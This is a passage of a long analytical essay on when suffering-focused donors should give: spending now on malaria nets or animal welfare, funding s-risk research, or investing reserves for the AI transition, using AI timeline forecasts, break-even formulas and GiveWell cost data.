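# When should suffering-focused donors spend? Relief now or reserves for AI-era suffering risks

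## The choice a suffering-focused donor faces

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that prioritize reducing suffering, especially intense suffering, over other goods, such as making people who already live well a little happier. Suffering-focused donors, the people and foundations that give on this basis, disagree about which causes to fund and when to spend. Advanced AI has sharpened the disagreement over timing because it could bring suffering on a far larger scale than any that exists today, and many forecasters now expect it within a few decades at most.

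A donor with $100,000 could spend it on present suffering, which here means the suffering of humans and animals alive now or in the next few years that known programmes can relieve, such as malaria in places without bed nets or the confinement of hens in cages. Or she could spend it on reducing suffering risks (s-risks), which are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed. The Center for Reducing Suffering (2025), a small research charity, lists six ways such suffering could come about. For example, people might exploit artificial beings that can feel, through coerced labour or huge simulations run without moral safeguards. Highly capable AI systems might come into conflict and lock in enormous suffering through threats and retaliation. Or humanity might carry factory farming, or a high-tech version of it, into space.

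Most of these scenarios involve transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The AI transition is the period, perhaps months or years, in which AI goes from matching human researchers to reshaping the world.

### Four uses for $100,000

The donor can buy relief now by giving the whole sum this year to a programme that reduces the suffering of people or animals within months.

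She can pay for s-risk work now, which is mostly research, training and outreach done by very small organisations. The Center for Reducing Suffering had long run on about $125,000 a year when it appealed for funds in 2025. It expected to need at least $200,000 for the following year and estimated its funding gap at $150,000 or more. Our donor could have closed two thirds of that gap. The Center said it could also use money beyond the gap, though perhaps only later, so an s-risk charity that receives a large enough gift today would hold part of it as savings.

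A donor can invest money for s-risk work until the dangers are closer and easier to see. Her reserve is the part of her budget that she invests for later giving.

She can also save for later relief, hoping that investment growth or better programmes will let her relieve more suffering in ten or twenty years than she could today.

A suffering-focused donor can help those who suffer now, fund s-risk work now, save for later relief, or save for the AI transition. Debates about AI and giving usually consider only the first and last options, which can mislead donors in either direction. Someone who becomes convinced that s-risks matter most may start saving at once, even though the few groups that work on s-risks are short of money. Someone persuaded by the case for investing may think it commits her to speculative AI causes, although a fund for malaria or farmed animals could grow in the same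 way.

Which cause to support and when to spend are therefore separate questions, and a donor can be sure of one answer but not the other. Still, the best time to spend can depend on the cause. A hen caged this year will be beyond help by next year, so waiting means a definite loss. The best time to influence an s-risk may be years away, or may already be passing. A donor choosing between relief now and saving for s-risk work is therefore choosing both a cause and a time to spend.

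### From centuries to years

Donors were debating when to give long before AI became a consideration. Julia Wise's *Giving now vs. later* gathers the early essays, including pieces by Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, the researcher Paul Christiano and the economist Robin Hanson, who titled his "More now means less later". Wise lists the main reasons for giving now. People may grow less altruistic with age and never give at all, giving sets an example to others, and solving a problem earlier spares more people, as eliminating smallpox in 1967 instead of 1977 would have done. The main reasons for waiting are that investments grow and donors learn which programmes work. Wise also mentions donor-advised funds, accounts that commit money to charity before the donor has chosen a recipient, as a way to guard against losing the resolve to give.

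Most of those essays dealt with global poverty and a delay of about a decade, but Hanson asked whether donors should save for centuries. Philip Trammell, an economist then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, built a formal model of the problem. Patient philanthropy became the name for investing money meant for charity in order to give more, or give better, later. *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'...* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, gives the example of $1,000 growing at 5% a year, which comes to about $125,000 after a century and $17 million after two.

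Trammell added two further reasons. Later generations will know more about how to do good, just as we know about bed nets and germs while a donor two centuries ago did not. It would also be a coincidence if money had the most influence now. He pointed out that a hundred-year lease costs about 90% as much as owning the land outright, so an investor can buy all use of the land after the first century for the remaining 10%. Because most people care little about the distant future, a patient investor can buy influence over it cheaply.

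The interview also covers the obvious objections. War, revolution or a financial collapse could destroy the fund. Later trustees could drift from its purpose, or stay faithful to a purpose that turns out to be morally wrong. The world could become so rich that the money no longer does much good.

Later in 2020, Tobias Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering applied the idea to suffering reducers and argued that they have more reason to wait than most donors who care about the long term, because serious s-risks are probably further off. He made an exception for scenarios where transformative AI comes soon. Six years later, several prominent forecasters consider such a scenario likely.

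### When the AI transition might come

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when transformative AI arrives. Published timelines differ by decades, partly because forecasters mean different things by "arrives".

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably exist at some point in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean an AI so capable that a company would rather have it alone than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Their estimates of the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35 to 65%.

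These forecasts have moved fast. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for a lesser milestone, the automation of coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August the group's dates barely shifted (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Then METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Under the most aggressive forecast in the August model, an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one the group now infers from METR's estimate had less than a 4% chance. Lifland moved his median for the superhuman researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

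That is a large shift to base mainly on one report. Anthropic also redacted the report's analysis of possible bottlenecks, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepts the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Ramez Naam is much more sceptical. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google on real research work, and finds that the length of task AI can reliably finish grew far more slowly between June and October than the well-known extrapolations predict. But Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures and is the company METR studied, so Naam and METR could both be right about the companies they looked at.

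Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full flexibility of a human mind, in 2028 or 2029. As recently as December 2025 he put it five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In a 2026 snapshot from the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system is November 2030, and the middle half of the distribution runs from March 2028 to October 2036. The median for "weakly general" AI, a less demanding milestone, is September 2027.

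The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey taken in April and May, gives later dates. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert gives a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by the 80% gives a rough unconditional chance of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at prediction, gave a median year of 2047 under the same condition.

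Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from the definition. The panel's AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel has probably also underestimated the pace of progress. Its median expert expected AI to manage software tasks of 3.4 hours at 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but METR had measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored the forecasts of the past 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. Experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. I would move the 2050 figure slightly earlier on this evidence,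 though 18 months of forecasts can't establish how long the last and hardest steps will take.

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks it is a mistake to choose just one of these forecasts. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he argues that because informed people continue to disagree, everyone should hold a wide distribution over arrival dates. His own has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval that runs from 3 to 100 years. He adds that planning around a single date means losing the chance to hedge against an early arrival and to make use of a late one. It would therefore be a bad plan for a donor to hold a reserve she can only use well if AI comes after 2040, or to spend so much that she has nothing left if AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2028.

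The donor needs to know how long a grant can still change what happens. None of these milestones quite marks the end of that period, which could come before AI transforms the economy or some time after.

### The break-even condition

Suppose she keeps one dollar until the AI transition. Three quantities decide whether this does more good than spending it on relief today. R is the real growth multiple, the number of dollars, after inflation, into which the one dollar has grown. p is the chance that she, or whoever then runs the reserve, can still spend the money as she intended. L is the leverage of money at that time, meaning the good a dollar does then relative to a dollar of relief today. Relief today counts as 1 by definition, so keeping the dollar wins if

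$$p \times R \times L > 1$$

R and p both depend on how long the donor waits. If the reserve earns a real return of r a year (its growth after inflation), then after T years R is (1 + r)^T. If there is a constant yearly chance δ that the money is lost or becomes useless, p is (1 − δ)^T. Economists would call δ the donor's discount rate, the rate at which the value she gives to spending falls with each year of delay. If L is 1, waiting is better only while (1 + r)(1 − δ) exceeds 1, or roughly while the return is higher than the yearly risk. The AI transition could make both formulas wrong by raising returns sharply or by making money worthless.

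Nobody knows T, so the donor has to average over her AI timeline. If w(T) is the probability that the transition comes in year T, the condition becomes

$$\sum_T w(T) \times p(T) \times R(T) \times L(T) > 1$$

Using the median date in the simple formula can give a different answer. A later transition allows more growth but also more years in which something can go wrong. L may also differ, depending on how well the world has prepared.

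Both formulas compare single dollars, but a donor allocating a whole budget faces diminishing returns. The parameter η measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as more is spent in the same period. The higher η is, the stronger the case for spreading the money over several years. Diminishing returns matter even to donors of modest means in this field, where $100,000 can close most of a charity's funding gap.

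The hardest of the three quantities to agree on is L. When the saved dollar goes to s-risk work, L hides a comparison between two very different kinds of good. Let c be the suffering that a dollar of relief prevents today, S the suffering that a catastrophe would contain, and q the amount by which a later dollar lowers the probability of that catastrophe. Then

$$L = \frac{q \times S}{c}$$

Researchers can roughly measure c by comparing people or animals that a programme reached with others that it did not, but no one has measured q. It is certainly tiny, and it could be negative if the work backfires, while S could be larger than all the suffering in history. A donor who multiplies q by S can get an L so large that p and R hardly matter. A donor who distrusts tiny probabilities, or who doubts that anyone can tell whether q is positive or negative, may put L below 1 and give everything to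 relief now. These two donors could disagree about L even if they agreed on every fact about markets and AI timelines.

Two of the comparisons avoid this problem. If the donor saves for later relief, L is today's price of relief divided by the later price, where the price of relief is what it costs to prevent a fixed amount of suffering. If that price doubles in real terms, L is one half, and waiting is worthwhile only if p × R exceeds 2. If she is choosing between s-risk work now and s-risk work later, S and c cancel, leaving p × R times the ratio of the later q to the present q. She still has to guess that ratio, but she doesn't have to decide how many cases of malaria a slightly smaller chance of catastrophe is worth.

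## What is lost when relief of present suffering is delayed

If a donor keeps her money for a year, someone she could have helped this year goes without, and next year the money helps someone else. Unless the second person matters less or costs more to help, the delay changes who suffers but not how much suffering there is. Many people find this repellent, since suffering seems urgent simply because it is happening now. Whether pain can matter more because of when it happens is an ethical question, but charities and their funders publish a good deal of evidence on whether help will cost more next year.

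### Does suffering count for more because it is happening now?

A person has a pure time preference if she gives a benefit less weight only because it comes later. William MacAskill, in *When should an effective altruist donate?* (2019), asks us to imagine a bomb hidden in some woods. In one version it kills a child next week, and in the other it goes off in a hundred years and kills a child who is not yet born. Planting the bomb seems no less wrong in the second version. A donor who gives priority to suffering has little reason to disagree, since an untreated burn will hurt as much in 2046 as it does today.

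She can still discount later spending for risk, as δ does in the break-even condition. The Stern Review on the economics of climate change, for example, discounts the future by 0.1% a year for the possibility of human extinction.

MacAskill allows for one other reason to favour the present. Many people believe they owe more to those they have some relationship with, such as fellow citizens, and a donor might feel this about everyone alive today. Hardly anyone believes the opposite, that strangers count for more. MacAskill thinks a reasonable person should give some weight to the view that we owe more to people we have a relationship with, since nobody knows for certain which moral view is right. He adds that this makes little difference to his own giving.

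Sung (2023), in *Time Bias and Altruism*, defends helping people now on different grounds, starting from our bias toward the near future. Most of us care less about our distant future than about the coming months, and we put off the dentist even when that means more pain in total. Sung argues that proper concern for other people means taking on their preferences, and they also care most about the near future. Suppose a woman cares twice as much about herself as about a stranger, but only half as much about herself in thirty years as about herself today. She then cares equally about the stranger now and herself in thirty years, so she should give up some of her own comfort beyond thirty years to help the stranger now. Her sacrifice can be tiny compared with the gain, since about $100 pays for the therapeutic food that a severely malnourished child needs for six to eight weeks.

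Most philosophers think it irrational to care less about one's distant future. Sung replies that the argument requires only that people do care less about it. Someone who discounts her own old age can't claim it is too precious to sacrifice any of it for others. Sung also points out that discounting is rational when the future is uncertain, but this brings us back to δ.

The argument is much stronger against saving for a luxurious retirement than against holding a reserve, because a patient donor is saving for other people. A child who catches malaria in 2036 has no bias towards 2026, and when she falls ill, her suffering will be in the present. Sung concedes in a footnote that if investment returns are large enough, a donor could be justified in investing now to give later.

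Robin Hanson thinks the case for waiting is much stronger. In *If More Now, Less Later*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that someone who saves a dollar gives up everything it could do for her now, including indirect benefits such as better health or a new skill, so she must expect the dollar and its interest to help her more later. If poor people save anything at all, or could borrow more but don't, they would therefore seem to prefer a larger gift later to a smaller one now. Hanson once held that waiting is better only if interest rates exceed the rate of economic growth. In this post he argues that any positive rate is enough, provided future need is as great as today's.

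Hanson's argument doesn't apply to people who save nothing and borrow as much as they can, and the very poor may often be in that position. Studies that MacAskill cites put the yearly return at 7 to 48% for iron roofs and 30 to 39% for unconditional cash transfers. A family that could earn 30% a year on a roof and hasn't bought one is probably short of cash, however much it cares about the future. Hanson accepts that helping such a family now may be better than helping it later, but replies that other families will be in the same position later, and the donor will have more money to help them.

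He also limits the argument to help that people could have bought for themselves. A two-year-old with malaria and a caged hen have no savings to reveal their preferences, so the donor has to compare the cost of relief now directly with its cost later.

### What relief costs today

GiveWell's benchmark for comparing programmes is the good done by giving cash to someone who lives on $2.15 a day, counting only what the cash lets her buy. Since May 2026, its bar for funding has been six times that benchmark (GiveWell, 2026).

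In the same month, GiveWell approved its largest grant so far, $276 million for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029 (May 2026)* (2026) rates the grant at 16 times its cost-effectiveness benchmark and expects it to avert about 67,000 deaths, at roughly $4,100 each. The money will buy 92 million nets, though GiveWell thinks about half as many would have reached people without the grant.

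GiveWell (2026) estimates that an earlier $9.6 million grant for nets in Ituri province reached about 400,000 children under five. Around a quarter would have slept under a net anyway, so about 300,000 gained protection, each for about a year and a half. Malaria kills roughly 1.1% of young children there each year, and nets prevent about half of those deaths. These figures imply about 2,500 averted deaths, or some 1,650 for each year of protection. After further adjustments, GiveWell estimates $3,700 per life saved. This result is rough, and the programme could be anywhere from 6 to 25 times as good as the benchmark, depending on where the true death rate lies within GiveWell's middle range.

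About four fifths of the benefit GiveWell counts here is averted death, and the rest is higher income in adulthood. A suffering-focused donor may care more about preventing fevers and parents' grief. But when she compares nets today with the same nets in ten years, the unit of benefit cancels out, so she can use GiveWell's figures for timing without accepting its values.

Cash does less good per dollar than nets, though it looks better than it used to. GiveDirectly (2024), a charity that hands out cash without conditions, reported that new research had led GiveWell to more than triple its estimate of the programme's value, to three to four times the benchmark. The benchmark leaves out lower mortality, better health and gains to the wider community, such as the income shopkeepers and neighbours earn when recipients spend their money. Even with the higher estimate, a dollar spent on the Congolese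 nets does four or five times as much good as a dollar given in cash.

The cost of relief for farm animals is harder to estimate. Mercy for Animals campaigns to persuade large companies to stop using eggs from caged hens. If a $100,000 campaign persuaded a company supplied by 500,000 hens to change two years earlier than it otherwise would, it would buy a million hen-years outside cages at ten cents each. If the company would have changed a month later anyway, each hen-year would cost $2.40. These numbers are invented, but a real estimate would also depend on when the company would have changed without the campaign.

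### How fast the price of relief changes

As poor people grow richer, a given sum of money helps them less. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares this decline with investment growth. It assumes that a dollar's value to someone is inversely proportional to her income, so doubling her income halves that value. Income at the 10th percentile of the world's population has grown by 2.62% a year over the past 35 years, while shares have returned about 5.2% a year after inflation over 125 years. At these rates, a donation invested in shares for ten years would do about 28% more good than one given now.

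That advantage depends heavily on the assumptions. The assumption about incomes is equivalent to setting η, which measures how quickly extra income loses value to a household as it gets richer, at 1. The post's author notes in a comment that GiveWell sometimes uses a higher value, 1.59. With that value, the gain from waiting ten years shrinks to about 10%, and a 1% yearly chance of losing the money removes it.

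Cash is the simplest case, because for most health programmes the price also depends on which opportunities other donors have already funded. In *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), Coefficient Giving, which advises Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's foundation Good Ventures, announced that it was halving its funding bar for global health and wellbeing. It will now pay up to $100 for a year of healthy life, while the old bar implied about $50. At a return of 5.2%, savings would take nearly 14 years to make up for a doubling of the price.

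However, the bar describes the least cost-effective grant a funder will accept, and some available grants are better. Lewars (2026), in *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history*, suggests that even if the Against Malaria Foundation's next project were only 12 times as good as the benchmark, it would still be twice as good as GiveWell requires. Lewars runs a fund and an advisory service for donors in this field, and discloses that interest. The price of relief can also fall. Coefficient Giving used its current bar in 2022 and 2023, then raised it and later lowered it again. A donor who had saved through 2023 could have bought relief at the margin for about half the price a year or so later, when the bar was higher.

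Over longer periods, the cost of relief can rise as the best opportunities are used up and fall as donors find new ones. MacAskill thinks that the best opportunities are probably getting worse overall. Eradicating smallpox cost about $27 per life saved, and no comparable opportunity remains. But donors keep finding good programmes. According to a comment on *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, GiveWell had three charities in 2015 that it thought were 5 to 10 times as good as cash transfers, and by 2018 it had seven that it thought were 5 to 15 times as good.

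MacAskill uses a simple model to show why waiting can do more good even while the typical opportunity gets worse. Each year there is a 10% chance that something twice as good as today's best option will appear. If it doesn't, the best existing option loses a fifth of its value. After seven years there is a 52% chance that the new opportunity has appeared, so the expected value of waiting is 1.04, compared with 1 for giving today. He leaves out the option of falling back on the old opportunity at its reduced value, and including it makes waiting break even after about five years. After two years, the expected value of waiting is still about 10% lower than that of giving at once. Waiting therefore suits a donor who is confident of having at least five years, and under many of the AI forecasts she would have less.

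Over a century, small differences in growth rates can determine whether giving now or investing saves more lives. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* (Bouchard, 2025) compares spending $10 billion on GiveWell's top charities now with investing it for 100 years. At $5,500 a life, the money saves about 1.8 million people today. Invested at 7%, it grows to $8.68 trillion. But if poor countries are by then as rich as the United States is today, saving a life may cost $7.5 million, as it does in the United States now, and the fund would save fewer than 1.2 million people. In this example, the cost of saving a life rises by about 7.5% a year, slightly faster than the fund grows. Waiting would save more people if a life cost less than about $4.8 million to save in 2126. If the fund earned 5.2%, it would save only about 210,000 people at $7.5 million each.

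A forum user called groundsloth replied to Bouchard that the case for patience requires only one large region to stay poor. This is possible, since MacAskill lists the Central African Republic, Liberia and Niger among countries where real income per person had not grown since 1980. But a donor who relies on stagnation is betting that the people she wants to help will stay desperate, and she would also have to reach them under whatever government has kept them poor.

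### Lasting harms and temporary gaps

Malaria can damage a child for life. Sung cites research on malaria eradication in the American South and Latin America, which suggests that a child who grows up free of the disease earns 50% more a year throughout adulthood. This lasting harm makes bed nets more valuable whether the donor buys them now or in ten years, because a child infected in ten years will suffer it too. The harm is a reason to buy nets now only if waiting increases the number of victims or makes them harder to help.

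Waiting may make it both harder and easier to help farm animals. In the United States, the number of animals raised for food rose from 1.8 billion in 1960 to 9.2 billion in 2015, as MacAskill notes, or about 3% a year. Growing prosperity reduces the number of poor people who need bed nets, but it increases the number of caged hens. A company that has just paid for new cages also has more reason to resist reform than one that is still planning its barns. This suggests that campaigns are most urgent where the industry is expanding fastest. But a successful campaign can help more animals in a larger industry, so a donor can't infer from growth alone that later campaigns will do less good per dollar.

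Later spending can't undo the harm some delays cause. GiveWell estimates that mosquito nets in the Congo stay in good condition for about 18 months, but distribution campaigns run 30 to 40 months apart, so many children go unprotected for a year or more. The 2026 grant sets aside about $54 million for additional campaigns in up to five of the worst-affected provinces. The timing is even tighter for seasonal malaria medicine, which young children need during the rainy season. GiveWell reported that cuts to foreign aid in 2025 disrupted these programmes. A larger donation the next year can't make up for the doses children missed that season.

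The cuts also created cost-effective opportunities for donors. The United States was the largest funder of the Global Fund, which pays for much of the world's malaria prevention. After the American cuts, the Global Fund reduced its malaria budget for the Congo by 12%, or $35 million. GiveWell estimated a 5% chance that anyone else would pay to distribute Ituri's nets. But the size of the gap was uncertain. In February 2026, after GiveWell had made its grant, Global Fund staff said the Fund might be able to keep its original commitments.

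GiveWell made nearly $50 million in grants in direct response to the cuts in 2025 (GiveWell 2025). GiveWell (2026) reported in July that about $50 million of its grants in the first part of 2026 also went to needs the cuts had created. A donor with money available when such a gap opens can buy relief unusually cheaply. This is a reason to spend quickly when a gap appears, and also to keep some money in reserve for the next one.

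### Do the benefits of relief compound?

Donors who want to give early often say that the benefits of giving grow over time. If a poor family can earn 30% a year on a cash gift, the money seems to grow faster with them than it could in the stock market.

MacAskill thinks this is a mistake, because nobody reinvests the family's gains in whatever would help the poor most. An investor can put each year's profit back into her best investment, but the family spends part of its extra income, and the rest spreads to shopkeepers, employers and relatives. In time the benefits spread so widely that they grow only as fast as the world economy, about 2.25% a year by MacAskill's estimate.

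Suppose the early burst of growth multiplies the benefit of a gift by m, after which it grows at the world rate g. Measured T years from now, a dollar given today is worth m(1 + g)^T. If the donor invests the dollar for a year at a return of r and then gives it, the benefit has one year less to grow. The ratio between giving next year and giving today is

$$\frac{(1+r)\,m\,(1+g)^{T-1}}{m\,(1+g)^{T}} = \frac{1+r}{1+g}$$

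The burst cancels out of the comparison between giving now and giving later, however large it is. If the donor's investments return 5.2% a year and the world economy grows 2.25%, waiting a year gains about 3%. Giving now is better only if m is falling by more than that each year, or if the donor's investments earn less than the world's growth rate, as safe ones often do. The high returns that poor families earn on small sums are a good reason to give to them, but they don't affect whether it is better to give now or later.

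The growth rate a donor's investments must beat to justify waiting depends on whom she helps. For cash transfers it is the growth of poor people's incomes, because each dollar matters less as they get richer. Wild animals don't get richer, and treating them for a disease will cost more only as the prices of vaccines, vehicles and labour rise, so an investment that grows faster than those prices buys more treatment later. MacAskill adds that rescuing animals from factory farms may have no compounding benefits. A donor who helps animals therefore needs a lower return to justify waiting than one who gives cash, as long as her opportunities to help don't shrink in the meantime.

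Bouchard objects to investing on poor people's behalf at all. If a philanthropist gives away $10 billion today and the recipients put it in an index fund, they or their heirs will have $8.68 trillion after a century, the same amount the philanthropist would have had by investing it. If they buy food and medicine instead, they presumably do so because it helps them more. The world's poorest people surely would not want a foundation to take half their income and invest it for them for twenty years, and in Bouchard's view, refusing to give them the money now amounts to much the same.

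Trammell replied to Bouchard that people care more about themselves than about their descendants. A donor who cares about both should therefore be more patient than today's recipients would like. groundsloth similarly argued that if the most cost-effective people to help will live three generations from now, their great-grandparents would spend much of the money given today before it reached them.

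Both replies depend on those descendants still being in great need. If incomes keep rising, the donor would be taking from people who suffer badly now to help people who will suffer less. If the poorest stay poor, or if the money is for animals, who don't inherit anything, Trammell's reply is much stronger. Bouchard's argument is therefore most persuasive for giving cash to poor families in countries likely to develop, which is the cause Bouchard chose.

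### When the AI transition may be near

The losses from waiting considered so far come only from the market or the price of relief. The AI transition could also end the need for relief, or the lives of the people who need it. Coefficient Giving expects that transformative AI, if the world handles it safely, could make people so much richer that global health would need far fewer donations. It therefore spends a fixed health budget faster when it thinks transformative AI is more likely or will arrive sooner. But it calls this a secondary reason for its increase in spending, and puts more weight on the money it expects other donors to bring.

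ScienceMon, a biologist in their thirties who had pledged to give to charity, reasoned in *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (2025) that if superintelligence is coming soon, they should give generously to global health now. In their view, they won't be around to help anyone in 2040 if it goes horribly, and nobody will need their help very much if it goes wonderfully.

Caleb Maresca replied that there are other possibilities. AI could take over most human work and leave billions of people without jobs or savings while making investors far richer. A reserve could then do a great deal of good. He added that even an AI transition that goes well for people might not go well for animals.

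Suppose transformative AI arrives in seven years. A donor can spend $3,700 on nets now and save one child, or invest it at 5.2% and have about $5,280 to spend on the same programme just after the transition. If prices haven't changed, that will save 1.43 children.

| After the transition | $3,700 spent today | $3,700 kept for seven years |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity is extinct | One child lives seven more years | Nothing |
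| Abundance ends poverty and malaria | One child survives to live in a rich world | Almost nothing |
| The need persists | One child lives a normal span | 1.43 children live a normal span |

Suppose also that the donor counts years of life, and that a child she saves would normally live another 60 years. If she expects either extinction or continuing need, waiting is better once the chance of continuing need is above about 22%. If she expects either abundance or continuing need, that chance has to be above 70%. Abundance is thus a much stronger reason to give now than extinction. Extinction would also cut short the life of a child she saves today, while a child who lives to see abundance might have a very long and good life.

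A suffering-focused donor cares mainly about the illness, death and grief that the nets prevent within the next two years, and that relief is just as valuable whatever happens in seven years' time. For her, waiting is better only if the need has more than a 70% chance of persisting, no matter how the remaining probability is split between extinction and abundance. If the price of saving a life rises by 2.62% a year, as the incomes of the poorest have done, the threshold rises to 84%. Any risk that she loses the money, or can't use it after the transition, raises the threshold further.

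Many people would put the chance that malaria still kills children on this scale after the transition well below 84%, so for child health a short timeline favours giving now. Farm animals are different, as Maresca's reply suggests. Prosperity has so far meant more factory farming, and a rich society after the transition could keep it going. If the donor thinks factory farming is 90% likely to continue and expects the cost of helping animals to stay the same, the calculation favours waiting. However, reforms may become harder as the industry grows, and the donor's savings may no longer be usable.

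Short timelines also affect which kind of relief to buy. For example, a pain-relief programme might prevent 10 units of suffering this year and nothing afterwards, while a campaign for an animal welfare law might prevent 2 units a year for 20 years, or 40 in all. If the AI transition ends the law's benefits, the two prevent the same amount of suffering when the transition is five years away, and pain relief prevents more when it is sooner. With a transition in three years, the law would prevent only 6 units.

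But the donor doesn't know when the transition will come. Suppose she thinks it will either come in three years or not come within 20. The campaign has the higher expected value unless she is more than 88% sure of the early date. Long-lasting reforms can therefore be the better choice even when an early transition seems likely, though the balance shifts towards quick relief as the date approaches. Some reforms might also outlast the transition, which would make the campaign better still.

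Relief that donors fund now often arrives months or years later. In December 2024, GiveWell paid for nets for a campaign in Ituri planned for mid-2026. In August 2025, when it approved the money to distribute them, it estimated only a 30% chance that the campaign would start by June 2026. The 2026 grant for the whole country pays for nets that will reach families between 2027 and 2029. If the AI transition comes in 2028, some of those nets will arrive too late, even though donors gave the money in 2026.

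This is a problem for anyone who plans to save her money and give it all away at the last minute. Tristan Cook, who had written about the question some years earlier, agreed in the exchange with ScienceMon that dumping money at the end would be "a bit silly", but he thought it reasonable to save less and spend at a higher rate. Jackson Wagner had once written that a funder who became convinced of imminent AI and rushed to buy quick relief, without trying to influence the transition, would be almost a parody. He later explained that he meant the largest donors, and that he admired anyone who gives to effective health charities. A donor who wants relief to arrive before the transition needs programmes that are already running and can expand within months.

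## What invested money can earn before and during the AI transition

The break-even condition uses a single number, R, for how much a reserve will have grown by the time the donor spends it. The malaria-net example assumed 5.2% a year, the long-run average return on shares after inflation. But shares can double or halve over a period as short as the donor's seven years.

### What a risky return is worth

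Because of diminishing returns, a donor loses more value when her reserve shrinks by $50,000 than she gains when it grows by the same amount, so she should accept a somewhat lower return if it is guaranteed. The certainty equivalent of a risky investment is the guaranteed return she would value equally.

Economists commonly assume that returns are lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the factor by which an investment grows in a year follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the value of spending W dollars is proportional to W^(1−η)/(1−η), or to log W when η is 1, then averaging over the bell curve and converting back into a yearly return gives

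$$\text{certainty equivalent} = e^{\mu + (1-\eta)\sigma^2/2} - 1$$

When η is 0, an extra dollar is always worth the same, and the formula gives the ordinary expected return. As η rises, volatility adds less to the result and eventually lowers it.

Tobias Baumann worked through two cases in 2020. In one, a donor borrows a dollar for every dollar of her own and puts everything into shares, with μ = 0.02 and σ = 0.4. Her expected return is 10.5%, but at η = 0.5 it is worth only about 6% to her. In the other, a more cautious donor with η = 1 holds an ordinary global share fund, with μ = 0.03 and σ = 0.2. She expects about 5%, which is worth 3%. Putting other values of η into the formula shows how much depends on it:

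| η | Ordinary share fund | Doubled exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 10.5% |
| 0.5 | 4.1% | 6.2% |
| 1 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 1.0% | −5.8% |

On these assumptions, borrowing to invest is worthwhile only if η is below about 0.83.

Baumann's returns are nominal, so with inflation at 2% the cautious donor earns about 1% in real terms. He also assumed that borrowing was free, which was nearly right in 2020, when interest rates were close to zero. If borrowing costs 4% and shares return no more than before, his bolder donor's doubled portfolio earns 2% before inflation instead of 6%.

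Safe investments have improved since then. Ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid about −1% a year in real terms in August 2020 and around 2% in 2025. Shares have a smaller advantage over these bonds than their average return suggests. In a comment on *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (2026), Michael Dickens, who writes about investing for charity, says he generally assumes a 5% real return on shares. With Baumann's volatility and η = 1, that is equivalent to a safe return of 2.9%, less than a percentage point above the bonds. Over seven years, 2.9% multiplies a reserve by 1.22, compared with 1.43 in the nets example. A donor this cautious should wait to buy nets only if she is at least 82% sure that the need will persist, up from 70%.

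Even 5% a year may be too much to expect at today's share prices. *Buying the Haystack Might Not Work This Year* (Dubach, 2026) compares the outlooks of two investment firms, Andreessen Horowitz and AQR. Andreessen Horowitz stresses how much revenue AI already brings in. AQR starts from how expensive American shares have become and, according to Dubach, expects shares in large US companies to return only 3.9% a year. Dubach notes that both firms have commercial reasons to favour their own view.

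### The claim that a reserve could grow 10 to 100 times

MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson, who has written reports on how fast AI might take off, think these figures leave out the most important factor. In the July 2026 Forethought podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, they argue that a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously should expect very high returns, plausibly 10 to 100 times the original sum, and that market prices don't seem to reflect this. Over seven years, a tenfold gain is a return of 39% a year, and a hundredfold gain is 93% a year.

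A forum user called OscarD had sketched how such returns could arise in a comment on Dickens's post. Suppose AI, robotics, semiconductors and their supply chains make up about 3% of the world's capital today and nearly all of it after an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. Then simply owning a slice of those industries would return about 30 times the money over roughly a decade. His sketch leaves out two things that a fuller version needs:

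$$R = G \times \frac{s_1}{s_0} \times d$$

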